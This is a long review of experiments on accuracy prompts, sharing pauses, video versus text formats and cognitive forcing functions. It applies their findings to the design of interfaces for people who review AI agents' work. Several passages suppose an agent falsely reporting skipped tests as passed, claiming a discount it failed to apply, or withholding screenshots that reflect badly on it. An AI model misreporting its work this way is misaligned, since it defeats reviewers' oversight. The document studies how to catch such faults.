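A group that pools its own experiments can include failures that never reached a journal, but all the studies then share the same methods and much the same materials. The sharpest dispute with outsiders was over politics, as some researchers argued that the prompts do little for American conservatives. The two sides eventually analysed the data together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), which covered 21 experiments with 27,828 people and ran the analysis in 70 ways, varying choices such as how to define a conservative. The prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70. The size of the effect depended on partisanship in half of the analyses that could show a partisan difference, and the prompt that asks people to rate one headline worked better for Democrats.

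So the critics were wrong that the prompts fail for conservatives, but they had some grounds for saying that the effect is uneven. The totals are so close to those of the earlier meta-analysis that most of the data are presumably the same. If so, this is a more thorough analysis of old evidence and adds little new evidence.

For *A cross-national examination of the effects of accuracy nudges*, Chan, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected new data in the United Kingdom, the United States and Hong Kong. Participants saw five true and five false posts. Two of the true posts carried a "True" label and two of the false posts carried a "False" label. Some participants first received an accuracy prompt. The prompt alone did not change how accurate people thought the posts were or how willing they were to share them, and the labels alone had no direct effect either. But people who received the prompt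 and then saw a "False" label found the false post less accurate and were less willing to share it.

With only ten posts, Chan and colleagues' study might have missed an effect as small as the one Pennycook and Rand report. In a separate experiment with over 34,000 people across 16 countries, a prompt did reduce the sharing of false claims, by 9.4%. Still, Chan and colleagues' result for the reminder and label combined resembles what De Neys's model predicts. A label gives people a reason to doubt a particular post, which a general reminder does not, and the reminder may have made people take the label more seriously.

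### How long the effect lasts, and what else is in the feed

Critics had also asked whether the effect wears off after a few headlines. Pennycook and Rand checked this in the eight experiments that recorded headline order. The gain in discernment was 0.065 over the first four headlines and 0.045 over the rest, a decline that was not statistically reliable. The effect therefore seems to last for 20 or 30 headlines, which is a single sitting. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, another article Pennycook and Rand published that year, lists persistence and habituation (the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal) as open questions.

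Most of these experiments also showed people only news, one item at a time, unlike a social media feed. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* describes a more realistic test, in which 1,524 Americans scrolled through a feed of 12 true headlines, 12 false ones and 48 ordinary social posts. They could share each post, like it, do both or move on. After an accuracy prompt, the gap between sharing true and false news widened by 1.7 percentage points, a result at the edge of statistical reliability. Sharing of false news fell by 8.8%, and the prompt had no detectable effect on the social posts or on what people liked.

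A third group got the prompt and a feed in which every news post had a purple border. The border was meant to show people where accuracy mattered, but they shared and liked more news of both kinds and gave less attention to the social posts. It seems to have drawn attention to the news without making people more critical of it. A coloured box around the risky steps in a transcript will probably make reviewers look at those steps more, but designers should test separately whether reviewers also judge them better.

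### Trials on Facebook and Twitter

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) reports two large trials that measured what people did rather than whether they said they would share a headline. In the first, researchers at Meta randomly divided 33,043,471 American Facebook users into two groups. Over three weeks in early 2023, one group saw an average of 3.2 accuracy prompts where the other group saw ordinary advertisements. Some prompts were images with tips for thinking before sharing. Others included a nine-second video that encouraged people to check for accuracy. Meta counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or an automatic classifier had flagged it.

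Few people share any misinformation in a given hour, so the analysis focused on the 2.1 million who had shared some in the week before the trial. In the hour after the first prompt, 2.13% of those who got one shared misinformation, compared with 2.19% of those who got an ordinary advertisement. That is a relative reduction of 2.6% and an absolute reduction of 0.057 percentage points, or one fewer person sharing misinformation for about every 1,750 recent sharers who received the prompt. The trial found no effect among users who had shared none the week before.

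Over the full three weeks, the difference disappeared, and about 72.5% of recent sharers in both groups shared some misinformation. Lin and colleagues conclude that the effect of each prompt probably lasts little longer than the visit in which the prompt appears, and that a sustained effect would require frequent prompts.

An academic team ran the Twitter trial in 2021 and 2022, using much more frequent prompts. The main results come from three of its four experiments. Those three included 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, posts about a "deep state" or hashtags from a Canadian protest against vaccination rules. Users in the treatment group who saw any of the advertisements saw about three a day for at least eight days. The team made 50 different videos so that people would not learn to ignore them, and the effect did not fade during the campaigns.

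Treated users shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. Only about 60% of them had seen any of the advertisements, and if the whole effect came from those users, they shared 6.3% less. However, low-quality links fell by only 0.02 percentage points as a fraction of each user's retweets, which is indistinguishable from no change. Lin and colleagues prefer to compare the counts directly. The count of other retweets barely changed, and the difference between the two effects was only narrowly significant (*p* = 0.04). That comparison is reasonable, but they had preregistered the fraction as a test of selectivity and found no significant effect. The evidence that the Twitter prompts made people more selective, rather than just slightly reducing their sharing overall, is therefore weak.

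The fourth experiment found no effect among 81,290 users who had shared poor sources, but not recently. When all four experiments were combined, the effect was no longer reliable. Lin and colleagues argue that a prompt can help only people who would otherwise have shared something false, and the Facebook results support this argument.

Two later advertising campaigns on the same platform, by then called Twitter/X, reached 967,640 users but did not test accuracy prompts. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* reports that half of a video campaign taught people to recognise emotional manipulation, to "inoculate" them against it, while other users saw an unrelated video. The researchers found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. Twitter/X matched advertisements to users only loosely, which added a lot of noise, so the null result provides little evidence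 about inoculation and no direct evidence about accuracy prompts.

In these campaigns, the researchers could get significant results in opposite directions depending on whether they measured the effect over one, six or 24 hours and which statistical method they used. An effect that shows up in only one time window could therefore be noise. The Facebook result is probably more reliable, because an hour is a natural length for a visit and the reduction also appeared separately in two of the three groups of prompts. Anyone who tests a prompt on reviewers should still choose the time window before looking at the data.

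### Pauses before sharing

An accuracy prompt comes once, before a series of decisions, while a pause comes at each decision. In *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, Fazio (2020) showed 501 people 24 political headlines, half of them false. The control group rated how likely they were to share each headline. The other participants had to explain how they knew each headline was true or false before rating it.

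People who wrote explanations were less willing to share false headlines, averaging 1.79 on a six-point scale compared with 2.11 in the control group. Willingness to share true headlines was about the same in both groups, at 2.20 and 2.17. In the explanation group, 39% gave at least one false headline a fairly high rating for sharing, compared with 57% in the control group. Explaining improved discernment more than the average accuracy prompt did, but it required people to write an answer for every headline.

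Fazio calls this adding friction. The request slows people down, but it also directs their attention to truth and makes them search their memory for a reason. Fazio points out that the experiment cannot separate these effects. Judging by Isler and Yilmaz's results with forced waits, the delay probably contributes the least.

The request to explain worked less well on headlines that people had already seen. Participants had seen half of the 24 headlines earlier in the session, when they rated their interest in reading each story. Explaining reduced the sharing rating by 0.42 for new false headlines and by 0.22 for repeated ones. Fazio suggests that repetition had made the false headlines seem truer, an effect that other studies have found. Reviewers often see an agent's statement several times, in its plan, then its messages, then its summary. If the effect carries over, asking for reasons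 at the end of a transcript may be too late, and it would be better to ask when the statement first appears.

*Self-certification* describes experiments with a stricter kind of pause, in which participants rated the accuracy of each post and could share only those they had marked as true. A separate group also rated each post just before deciding whether to share it, but could share it regardless of their rating. By design, the certification rule prevents people from sharing posts they admit are false, but it cannot stop them from sharing false posts they believe. A box in which a reviewer certifies that the work is correct has the same limitation. It might deter a reviewer who has noticed a fault and wants to let it go, but not one who has missed the fault and honestly believes the work is correct.

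In June 2020, Twitter began prompting some users to open an article before retweeting it, partly to discourage misinformation (Wagner, 2020, *Read before you RT*). This prompt, Twitter's best-known pause, told users that "headlines don't tell the whole story" but did not mention accuracy (Inquirer Technology, 2020, *How are Twitter users responding to the platform’s ‘read the news story’*). Three months later, Twitter announced the results of the test, which covered only its Android app. It reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, the number opening an article before retweeting it rose by 33%, and some people decided not to retweet (quoted in Neowin, 2020).

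These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rate. A 33% rise could mean that the number of people opening the article went from 10 in 100 to about 13, or from 60 to about 80. The announcement also gave no figures on whether the articles people then shared were any better. People can also open an article with one tap and not read it.

An oversight interface could easily copy this prompt by asking reviewers to open the log before they approve. Reviewers would very likely open more logs. That would not have helped with the pizza order in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, because the log itself was wrong.

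### An appeal that made people share less of everything

Porter, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation*, tried a blunter message. They based it on research into bystanders, who often fail to help in an emergency because they assume someone else will, but are more likely to act when addressed directly. The message said that people were spreading lies online and others believed them. It told readers "You have the power to make a difference" and urged them to call out fake news when they saw it.

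In the first of three experiments, with 2,971 people, the appeal lowered belief in false posts and reduced willingness to share them by 0.25 of a point on a six-point scale. Porter and colleagues had planned to analyse only the false posts, and the appeal succeeded on their measure of "sharing discernment", which was willingness to share those posts.

The second experiment had 2,481 participants and a more realistic mix of 16 posts. Three were false, one was a news story that fact-checkers had confirmed as true, and 12 were popular items such as a Peanuts cartoon. This time the appeal reduced sharing of the true story slightly more than sharing of the false ones. In the third experiment, with 4,900 participants and the same posts, it reduced sharing of all three kinds of post. Another group in that experiment received an accuracy prompt, which had no reliable effect.

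The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones, in points on a six-point scale. An asterisk marks a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Intervention | Sharing of false items | Sharing of true items | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts, 20 pooled experiments | −0.17 | +0.03* | +0.19 |
| Explaining how you know, for each headline | −0.32 | +0.03* | +0.35 |
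| Bystander appeal, second experiment | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Bystander appeal, third experiment | −0.20 | −0.16 | +0.04 |
| Accuracy prompt, third bystander experiment | −0.06* | −0.05* | +0.01 |

The bystander appeal mostly made people more inclined to reject items in general, whether true or false, although on false items alone it looks about as effective as the pooled accuracy prompts. The set had only one true news story, so the figures for true items depend heavily on it. But people also became less willing to share the cartoons and inspirational sayings, by 0.11 in the third experiment, which gives some support to the idea of a general shift.

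Porter and colleagues suggest two explanations. The appeal may have stirred people up without giving them a chance to deliberate about which posts were false, or it may have made the choice one-sided. Sharing any post risks spreading a lie and not sharing doesn't, so a person who is unsure will share less of everything. They propose a version that also encourages people to promote true information. The second explanation would apply equally to an oversight screen that warns reviewers about the harm a faulty agent can do but not about the harm of rejecting good work.

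Porter and colleagues' null result for the accuracy prompt is harder to explain. Their sample was large enough to detect a very small effect, so chance is unlikely to explain it. They do not conclude that such prompts never work, and they note that they tested few posts. If the three false posts seemed believable, little effect would be expected, given the correlation that Pennycook and Rand found.

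### From sharing news to auditing an agent

Accuracy prompts help when a person could judge an item correctly but is thinking about something else, such as whether a post in their feed is funny. An auditor is given a transcript to find out whether it is sound, so a reminder to think about accuracy would mostly repeat the instructions.

*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone (2024)* reports a group of experiments in which people judged which headlines were true. Neither an accuracy prompt nor an inoculation video made them better at this on its own. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the video did teach people to spot emotionally manipulative language, but they only became better at telling true headlines from false ones when they also had an accuracy prompt. Presumably they learned from the video what to look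 for, and the prompt led them to apply it when judging truth. This would suggest pairing any reminder to auditors with a lesson on recognising a particular kind of fault, such as a skipped test that the agent has reported as passed. The combination may not work as well on transcripts, but it is a better candidate than a reminder alone.

It is also discouraging that the prompts had the largest effect on headlines that already looked doubtful, because an agent's errors often look fine. The person who ordered the pizza would probably have said yes if the screen had asked whether the log was accurate.

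Inattention may be more of a problem when an agent asks for permission in the middle of a task, because a user deciding whether to allow an action may be thinking about finishing the task rather than whether the action is right. A designer could test this by copying the first COVID-19 experiment. One group of reviewers would decide whether to allow a set of actions, and another would judge whether each action was correct and within the user's instructions. If the second group did much better on the same items, the first group had knowledge it was not using, and a prompt might help. If both groups did equally badly, reviewers would need better evidence or more training.

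Even if the full effect of these prompts carried over to oversight, it would be small. Suppose that reviewers miss 70 of every 100 faulty outputs. A 10% reduction, as in the survey experiments, would leave 63 missed, and a 2.6% reduction, as on Facebook, would leave about 68. Lin and colleagues argue convincingly that small effects are worth having on social media, because followers cannot pass on a post that a person never shared with them. Audits usually lack this multiplying effect. The prompts are cheap enough that a company with thousands of reviewers might still want one, provided that it also checks for an increase in false alarms.

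Lin and colleagues' supplement includes a comparison with a much more specific intervention, Facebook's response to fact-checks. They took posts that regular sharers of misinformation had reshared during the Facebook trial and looked at when fact-checkers had identified each one as false. Once a post is identified as false, Facebook labels it, warns anyone who tries to share it and may show it to fewer people. Resharing almost stopped after that point. This was not an experiment, and some of the drop must come from fewer people seeing the post or from old news losing its appeal. But the drop was much larger than the 2.6% reduction, and it fits Chan and colleagues' finding that the reminder worked only together with a "False" label. For an auditor, the equivalent of the label would be an automatic flag on one line of the transcript, such as a total that doesn't match the cart, though the auditor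 would then have to decide how far to trust the flag.

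## Experiments comparing video, audio and text

Flagging a line of a transcript only works if the reviewer is reading text. An interface could also present the same agent run as a screen recording or a series of screenshots, and psychologists have long suspected that the format of a message changes how people think about it. One hypothesis is that video encourages people to judge quickly from the speaker's manner, while text encourages them to scrutinize the argument.

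Chaiken (1980) distinguished two ways people come to accept a message, which correspond roughly to deliberate and intuitive judgment. In systematic processing, people take in the arguments and accept the conclusion if the arguments convince them. In heuristic processing, they accept the conclusion because of some other cue, such as a trait of the speaker. Video offers more of these cues than text does. It also plays at a set pace, so viewers cannot easily go back over a doubtful point.

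### Easy messages, difficult messages and likable speakers

*An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change* (Chaiken, 1975), a master's thesis supervised by Alice Eagly, tested an early version of this idea on 252 students. They believed they were evaluating a law school's training programme. Each student spent about seven minutes reading, hearing or watching a video of a law student's argument that a company need not compensate its workers for an unpaid Christmas bonus. Half got an easy version with about 20 words per sentence. The other half got the same content with about 30 words per sentence and less familiar vocabulary.

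The table shows how far opinions moved towards the company's side on a 15-point scale, compared with 47 students who received no argument.

| | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy version | 2.94 | 3.75 | 4.78 |
| Difficult version | 4.73 | 2.32 | 3.02 |

Video was the most persuasive for the easy version and text for the difficult one. Readers understood both versions about equally well, presumably because they could reread hard sentences, but listeners and viewers understood less of the difficult one. *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (Stiff and Mongeau, 2016) describes the same pattern in a study of this design that Chaiken and Eagly published in 1976. The overall pattern in the thesis was statistically strong, but under a strict test the gap between text and video was not reliable for either version alone.

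Chaiken had expected video to make people less critical, but found little direct evidence that it did. An actor delivered the speech either confidently or hesitantly. The students noticed the difference, but it had no significant effect on their opinions. Students who found the experience pleasant agreed more with the message, and pleasantness predicted agreement about as well as the amount they remembered did.

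The experiment also cannot show which format leads to better judgment, because every student received the same three arguments and agreeing with them was not a mistake. To test whether readers scrutinise arguments more, the experiment would have needed to include some bad ones and compare how often readers and viewers rejected them.

Chaiken and Eagly's 1983 work gives more support to the idea that video makes people give more weight to the speaker. Stiff and Mongeau report that it found a likable speaker more persuasive on video than in audio or text, and an unlikable one less persuasive. Two studies from the 1970s found much the same for trustworthy and untrustworthy speakers. Viewers therefore seem to judge partly by the person, which can make them more sceptical as well as more trusting.

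### Believing that an event happened and being persuaded by it

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, distinguished believing that something really happened from being persuaded by the message. For example, people might believe that a senator really called for free college tuition without coming to agree with the senator. Their two experiments, with 7,609 Americans, used 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each of three or four messages, participants watched the clip, read a detailed transcript that also described the pictures, or received nothing.

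The results are in standard deviations.

| | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video compared with text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video compared with text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, text compared with nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to share, video compared with text | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Video made people noticeably more confident that the event had taken place but only slightly more likely to agree with the message. The largest gain in agreement for any clip was smaller than the smallest gain in belief. The effects did not differ consistently with people's scores on a cognitive reflection test. If video worked mainly by encouraging quick judgment, it should affect people with low scores more, so this result is some evidence against that hypothesis.

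All 72 clips were genuine, however, so people were right to believe that the events had happened. The extra belief could mean that video helps people recognise real events, or that people trust whatever they see on video. An experiment would need to include fakes to distinguish between these explanations.

### Telling real speeches from fabricated ones

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report five experiments with real and fake speeches in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024). They used 32 short speeches attributed to Donald Trump or Joe Biden, half of them real. For the fakes, voice actors read invented scripts, and an algorithm altered real footage so that the president's lips matched the words. Participants saw each speech in one of several formats and judged whether it was real. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants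 that half the speeches were fake and gave the answer after each one. They also collected judgments from 41,313 people who found the website on their own.

The third experiment used more convincing fakes, with voices from a text-to-speech system trained on the presidents' own speech. Its participants received no feedback and did not know how many speeches were fake.

| Format | First experiment, 501 recruits | First experiment, 41,313 visitors | Third experiment, 1,006 recruits |
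|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% correct | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 65% (with or without subtitles) | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% | 74% |

People were best at discerning real from fake when they had both sound and picture. The recruits in the first experiment correctly identified 87% of the fake videos and 85% of the real ones, which gives a *d′* of about 2.2. Accuracy on transcripts was 57%, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.35 if people made both kinds of error equally often.

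Groh and colleagues conclude that people relied more on how something was said than on what was said. Their choice of speeches probably exaggerates this. They balanced speeches that fitted a president's known views with speeches that clashed with them, so the words were presumably a weak clue by design. The voices also belonged to two of the most familiar speakers in the world, and people might gain much less from hearing a stranger.

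People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were only slightly more accurate. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points for each of the test's three problems a person had solved. This implies a gap of about 6 points between someone who solved none and someone who solved all three, compared with 29 points between transcripts and video with sound. Extra time did not explain the differences between formats. In the third experiment, people spent 7 seconds longer on silent videos than on audio and paused them more often, but were no more accurate.

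### Asking directly, and adding genuine footage

In the fifth experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people what came to mind after each speech, without mentioning fakes. Three of the researchers then read the answers for signs of suspicion. Participants expressed suspicion about 32.4% of the fake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. For transcripts, the figures were 7.3% and 4.8%. Video therefore kept its advantage when participants weren't prompted to consider authenticity, but they expressed no suspicion about most of the fakes.

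When the second experiment asked directly about videos with the same kind of synthetic voice, people identified 72% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 14% of the real speeches. The *d′* is about 1.1 with the open question and 1.7 with the direct one, while the threshold measure *c* changes more, from 1.0 to 0.25. If the samples are comparable, the direct question mainly made people more willing to call a video fake, with a smaller gain in discernment. Some people asked the open question may also have had doubts they did not write down.

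Half the participants in the fifth experiment first saw an obvious deepfake in which a man's face and glasses changed shape. They then expressed suspicion of more speeches than the other participants did, by 7.4 percentage points for fake speeches and 6.3 points for real ones, but only the increase for real speeches was statistically reliable. This suggests that seeing a vivid example of a fault can make people more suspicious without making them better at finding other faults.

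The fourth experiment is particularly relevant to oversight because all its footage was real. Groh and colleagues took 16 real speeches and played each with either the president's own voice or an actor's. With sound alone, 206 participants recognised the actor about 85% of the time and the president 76%. When they also saw the footage, they recognised the actor about 75% of the time and the president 84%. The footage made people more willing to believe that a voice was authentic, but no better at telling the two apart (*d′* was about 1.7 in both formats).

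### Whether better synthetic video has removed the advantage

The fakes in these experiments are now old, but Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *Sure Enough to Share?*. In November 2025, they showed 973 Americans everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, mixed with real footage. Participants judged 18 silent clips each and were right 62.5% of the time, with an average *d′* of 0.66. Their average certainty was close to their accuracy, at 64%, but calibration varied widely between people. Overconfident participants were more inclined to call clips human-made and more willing to share them.

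How accurately people detect AI-generated video depends heavily on how the clip was made. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, which they could replay as often as they liked. Participants recognised 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image as AI-generated, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had generated from a written description. They also mistook 36% of real clips for AI, so their sensitivity (*d′*) for the Veo 3 clips was only about 0.2.

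Participants in Sarfraz and colleagues' study judged that about 46% of the clips were AI-generated, by the study's own averages, when half were. Any lean was therefore slightly away from suspecting AI, although Sarfraz and colleagues say that people leaned towards it.

Results vary just as widely in other tests. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged clips correctly 75.3% of the time. They easily spotted obvious changes of style but had more trouble with clips from Veo 2, an earlier Google model, because the motion was coherent. In *SynthForensics* (2026), people saw a synthetic video of a person beside a real one and marked the synthetic one as fake only 40.2% of the time. They could also answer that both or neither were fake, so random guessing would not be expected to score 50%.

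None of these studies compared video with a transcript. Xue and colleagues and Sarfraz and colleagues also removed the sound, which had helped people most in Groh and colleagues' first experiment. Their results are closer to the 64% that people scored there on silent video without subtitles than to the 86% they scored with sound. The best direct evidence is still Groh and colleagues' third experiment, in which people scored 16 percentage points higher on video than on transcripts, down from 29. The better fakes probably explain part of the drop, but participants also received no feedback and were not told what share of the items were fake, which may have contributed. The advantage has probably shrunk further, but nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with current generators. If sound and picture stop containing any sign of forgery, viewers will have to judge a video by its content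 or its source.

Signs of forgery can mislead people too. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed 365 people a seven-minute lesson about viruses, with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice, both or neither. The script was always the same, but flaws in the synthetic versions made the lesson less credible. They hardly affected how much people learned. The fakes date from 2023, so newer ones might reduce credibility less. In two earlier experiments, visually distorting a genuine recording also made it less credible. A visual flaw may be good evidence that someone altered a video, but it is weak evidence about whether the presenter is right about how measles spreads.

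### The cue that settles the question

A format helps when it carries the cue that settles the question. Video need not make people more gullible or more discerning in general, so these studies don't conflict. Groh and colleagues asked whether a president had said certain words, and a wrong voice or a badly matched mouth is direct evidence about that. In the Christmas bonus experiment, people judged whether an argument was convincing. The evidence was in the argument, and people with a difficult version needed to be able to reread it. The genuine footage in the fourth deepfake experiment contained little evidence about whose voice was playing, so it changed how much people trusted the voice without improving their discernment.

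This also weakens the link between text and good judgment. People can recognise a familiar voice quickly and with little effort, so many of the correct answers in the deepfake experiments were probably intuitive. Someone with only a transcript could deliberate at length about whether Biden would say such a thing and still have almost no evidence to judge by.

The effect of format also depends on the person judging. Stiff and Mongeau cite a study by Grabe, Kamhawi and Yegiyan in which people with no more than a high school education remembered more news from television than from newspapers or the internet, while people with advanced degrees remembered more from the written formats. Reviewers who read technical material every day may therefore learn more from a log than other people would.

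### Screen recordings, screenshots and text logs

No published experiment appears to have compared how well people find faults in agent runs using screen recordings and using text logs of the same runs. The deepfake experiments are a poor substitute because their participants looked for signs of forgery, whereas a screen recording of an agent is normally genuine. If the agent's summary is false, the recording can help only by showing something that conflicts with it. The summary is also usually plain text, without a voice or face that might reveal the falsehood.

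A company could add a friendly synthetic presenter to read the summary aloud. Chaiken and Eagly's 1983 results suggest that reviewers would then judge the work partly by the presenter, even though its manner would be the same whether or not the discount code had worked.

Genuine footage could also make a false summary more believable, as it did for the actors' voices. Suppose a recording shows the agent typing a discount code and clicking "Apply", but ends before the shop rejects the code. Everything in the recording is real, yet it seems to support the false claim that the agent applied the discount.

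The table compares what a reviewer could learn from each kind of record.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Screen recording | Screenshots | Text log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the shop accepted the code | Yes, if it continues until the page responds | Yes, if one shows the page after it responds | Only if the software saved the response |
| Whether an error message appeared and vanished | Yes, but a viewer can miss it | Only if one caught that moment | Only if the software saved the message |
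| Whether the agent deleted a file with a background command | No, if nothing appeared on screen | No, if nothing appeared on screen | Yes, if the software records every command |
| Whether a figure in the summary came from a source | Yes, if the source was on screen, but finding it may take a long time | Yes, if one shows the source | Yes, by searching for the figure, if the software saved the source |

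A screen recording is the best of the three for showing the order and timing of events, such as an agent clicking "Buy" before the price had finished updating. But a reviewer cannot easily search it, and watching it at normal speed takes as long as the run itself. Screenshots are quicker to check and let the reviewer study one page for as long as they want, but they miss what happens in between. If the agent chooses which screenshots to provide, it may also leave out pages that reflect badly on it. Software that takes a screenshot after every action avoids this problem.

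Text logs can contain exact commands, file names and error codes, and reviewers can search them and reread difficult passages. However, a log often mixes output from programs or websites with the agent's own statements about what it did, and the two look alike. A record that a test passed is good evidence if it came from the testing program, but much weaker evidence if the agent wrote it. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, a picture of the cart would have exposed the error in the pizza log, but so would text that the software had copied from the cart.

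Before choosing a format, a designer should therefore decide which faults reviewers need to find. Most work will probably call for a mix of formats, such as a searchable log with a screenshot of each step. Magentic-UI already provides screenshots and a live browser view alongside its text.

To test whether a mixture of formats works better than a log alone, researchers could plant known faults in some agent runs, include other runs without faults, and give different groups of reviewers different records of the same work. Some faults would need to be visible only on the screen and others only in the log. If all the faults were of one kind, the test would favour whichever format showed them, much as Groh and colleagues' balanced set of speeches gave people with transcripts little evidence to judge by.

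## Experiments that make people think before accepting AI advice

Reviewers can fail to look at the right evidence even when it is on the screen, because the agent's summary has already given them an answer. A designer can delay that answer or make people do something before they can accept it. Measures like these, designed to make a person reason about a case first, are called cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine, where it covers checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Most of the evidence about AI comes from experiments in which people make decisions with advice that researchers have deliberately made wrong in some cases.

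### Finding the carbohydrates on a plate

Much of this work starts from an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement from lists of about ten, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time.

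A simulated AI gave the advice. On three meals in every twelve, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and recommended removing the runner-up, which contained little. Some participants had no AI at all. Two designs showed the advice at once, along with the ingredients the AI had recognised and an explanation giving the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for each replacement. One of these two also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three designs were forcing functions:

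- Participants chose without help, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.
- Participants saw no advice unless they clicked a button to ask for it.

Buçinca and colleagues had a different reason for each design. People who answered before seeing the AI's advice might be curious about why the AI disagreed, people who had to wait for the advice might form a guess and test the advice against it, and people who had asked for an explanation might actually read it.

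The analysis covers 199 people, each of whom used two of the designs. It leaves out 49 others who mostly chose ingredients that weren't on the plate, so the least attentive people are missing. The table shows results for the meals where the AI was wrong, with the three forcing designs pooled.

| Meals with wrong advice | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
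| Removed the one the AI suggested | | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on both choices | | 30% | 26% |

Forcing people to think before accepting the AI's advice reduced overreliance on the first choice by 16 percentage points. Overreliance on the whole decision fell by 4 points, which could easily be due to chance, although people did get more of these decisions right. Most of the people who stopped following the AI on the first choice seem to have found the right ingredient, because the rate of other mistakes on that choice stayed at about 26%.

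People with no AI still did much better on these meals. The advice lowered participants' scores on the first choice by 41 points (from 49% to 8%), and forcing recovered 19 of those points.

The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another, so the plain 30-second wait did about as well as making people answer first, though a sample of this size could have missed a difference. Forced waits had no effect in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, but their participants were not waiting for advice. In the meal experiment, the wait kept a wrong answer out of sight while people looked at the food.

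### The effect on good advice

Across meals with right and wrong advice combined, forcing made no difference. People removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% of the time when they saw the advice immediately. Since forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong, it must have led to worse choices when the AI was right.

Buçinca and colleagues do not separately report how often people rejected correct advice, but it can be estimated from their averages. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so when advice was shown at once, people removed the right ingredient on about (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 72% of the meals where the AI was right. The same calculation gives 67% for the forcing designs. With those designs, people therefore rejected about 33% of the right advice instead of 28%, and about 52% of the wrong advice instead of 36%. That would raise *d′* from roughly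 0.2 to 0.5, so the forcing designs probably made people a little better at telling good advice from bad, as well as more inclined to reject advice in general. The 5-point increase in rejected good advice is small enough to be noise.

In this experiment, the gain from rejecting more bad advice and the loss from rejecting more good advice cancelled out because the AI was wrong so often. If it had been wrong on 1 meal in 100, the same rates would have produced about 30 extra rejections of good advice for every extra rejection of bad advice. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have removed the right ingredient 75% of the time, more often than either group did.

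### Ratings, and people who like to think

Designs that require effort may annoy people. Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, though the direct comparison shows a weaker trade-off. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but not reliably less trustworthy or less pleasant to use, and the ratings of difficulty were almost identical.

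The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, the people who did best tended to trust and like the system least. This could be because annoying designs worked better, or because people who noticed the AI's mistakes thought less of it afterwards.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median on need for cognition, the trait of enjoying effortful thought. They conclude that forcing mostly helped the high group. The share of that group who got both choices right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%, while the share of the low group rose from 3% to 6%, a rise that was not statistically significant.

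Overreliance on the first choice fell from 77% to 57% in the high group and from 50% to 37% in the low group. Only the high group's drop was reliable, but each group's overreliance fell by 26% relative to its starting level. The low group started lower because it made more mistakes of its own, not because it was better at catching the AI's. The two groups may therefore have responded similarly to forcing, with the high group better able to finish the task once it had started thinking. The high group also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the low group's ratings did not reliably change.

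### Whether a check is worth the effort

Forcing functions are meant to interrupt a habit of accepting AI advice without thought. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) instead describes this acceptance as a choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain. If engaging seems worthwhile, they do the task themselves or check the AI's answer, perhaps with the help of an explanation. Otherwise they accept the answer.

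The account can be written as a rough inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal it, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *C* the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

$$p \times q \times L > C$$

Suppose a reviewer believes that 5% of an agent's summaries are wrong, that a check would catch 80% of the errors, and that each missed error would take them 50 minutes to fix. They would then expect a check to save them 0.05 × 0.8 × 50 = 2 minutes on average, so they will skip a check that takes ten minutes but make one that takes ten seconds. This calculation includes only the reviewer's own beliefs and losses, so an error that would be a disaster for a customer may count for little if the reviewer never hears about it.

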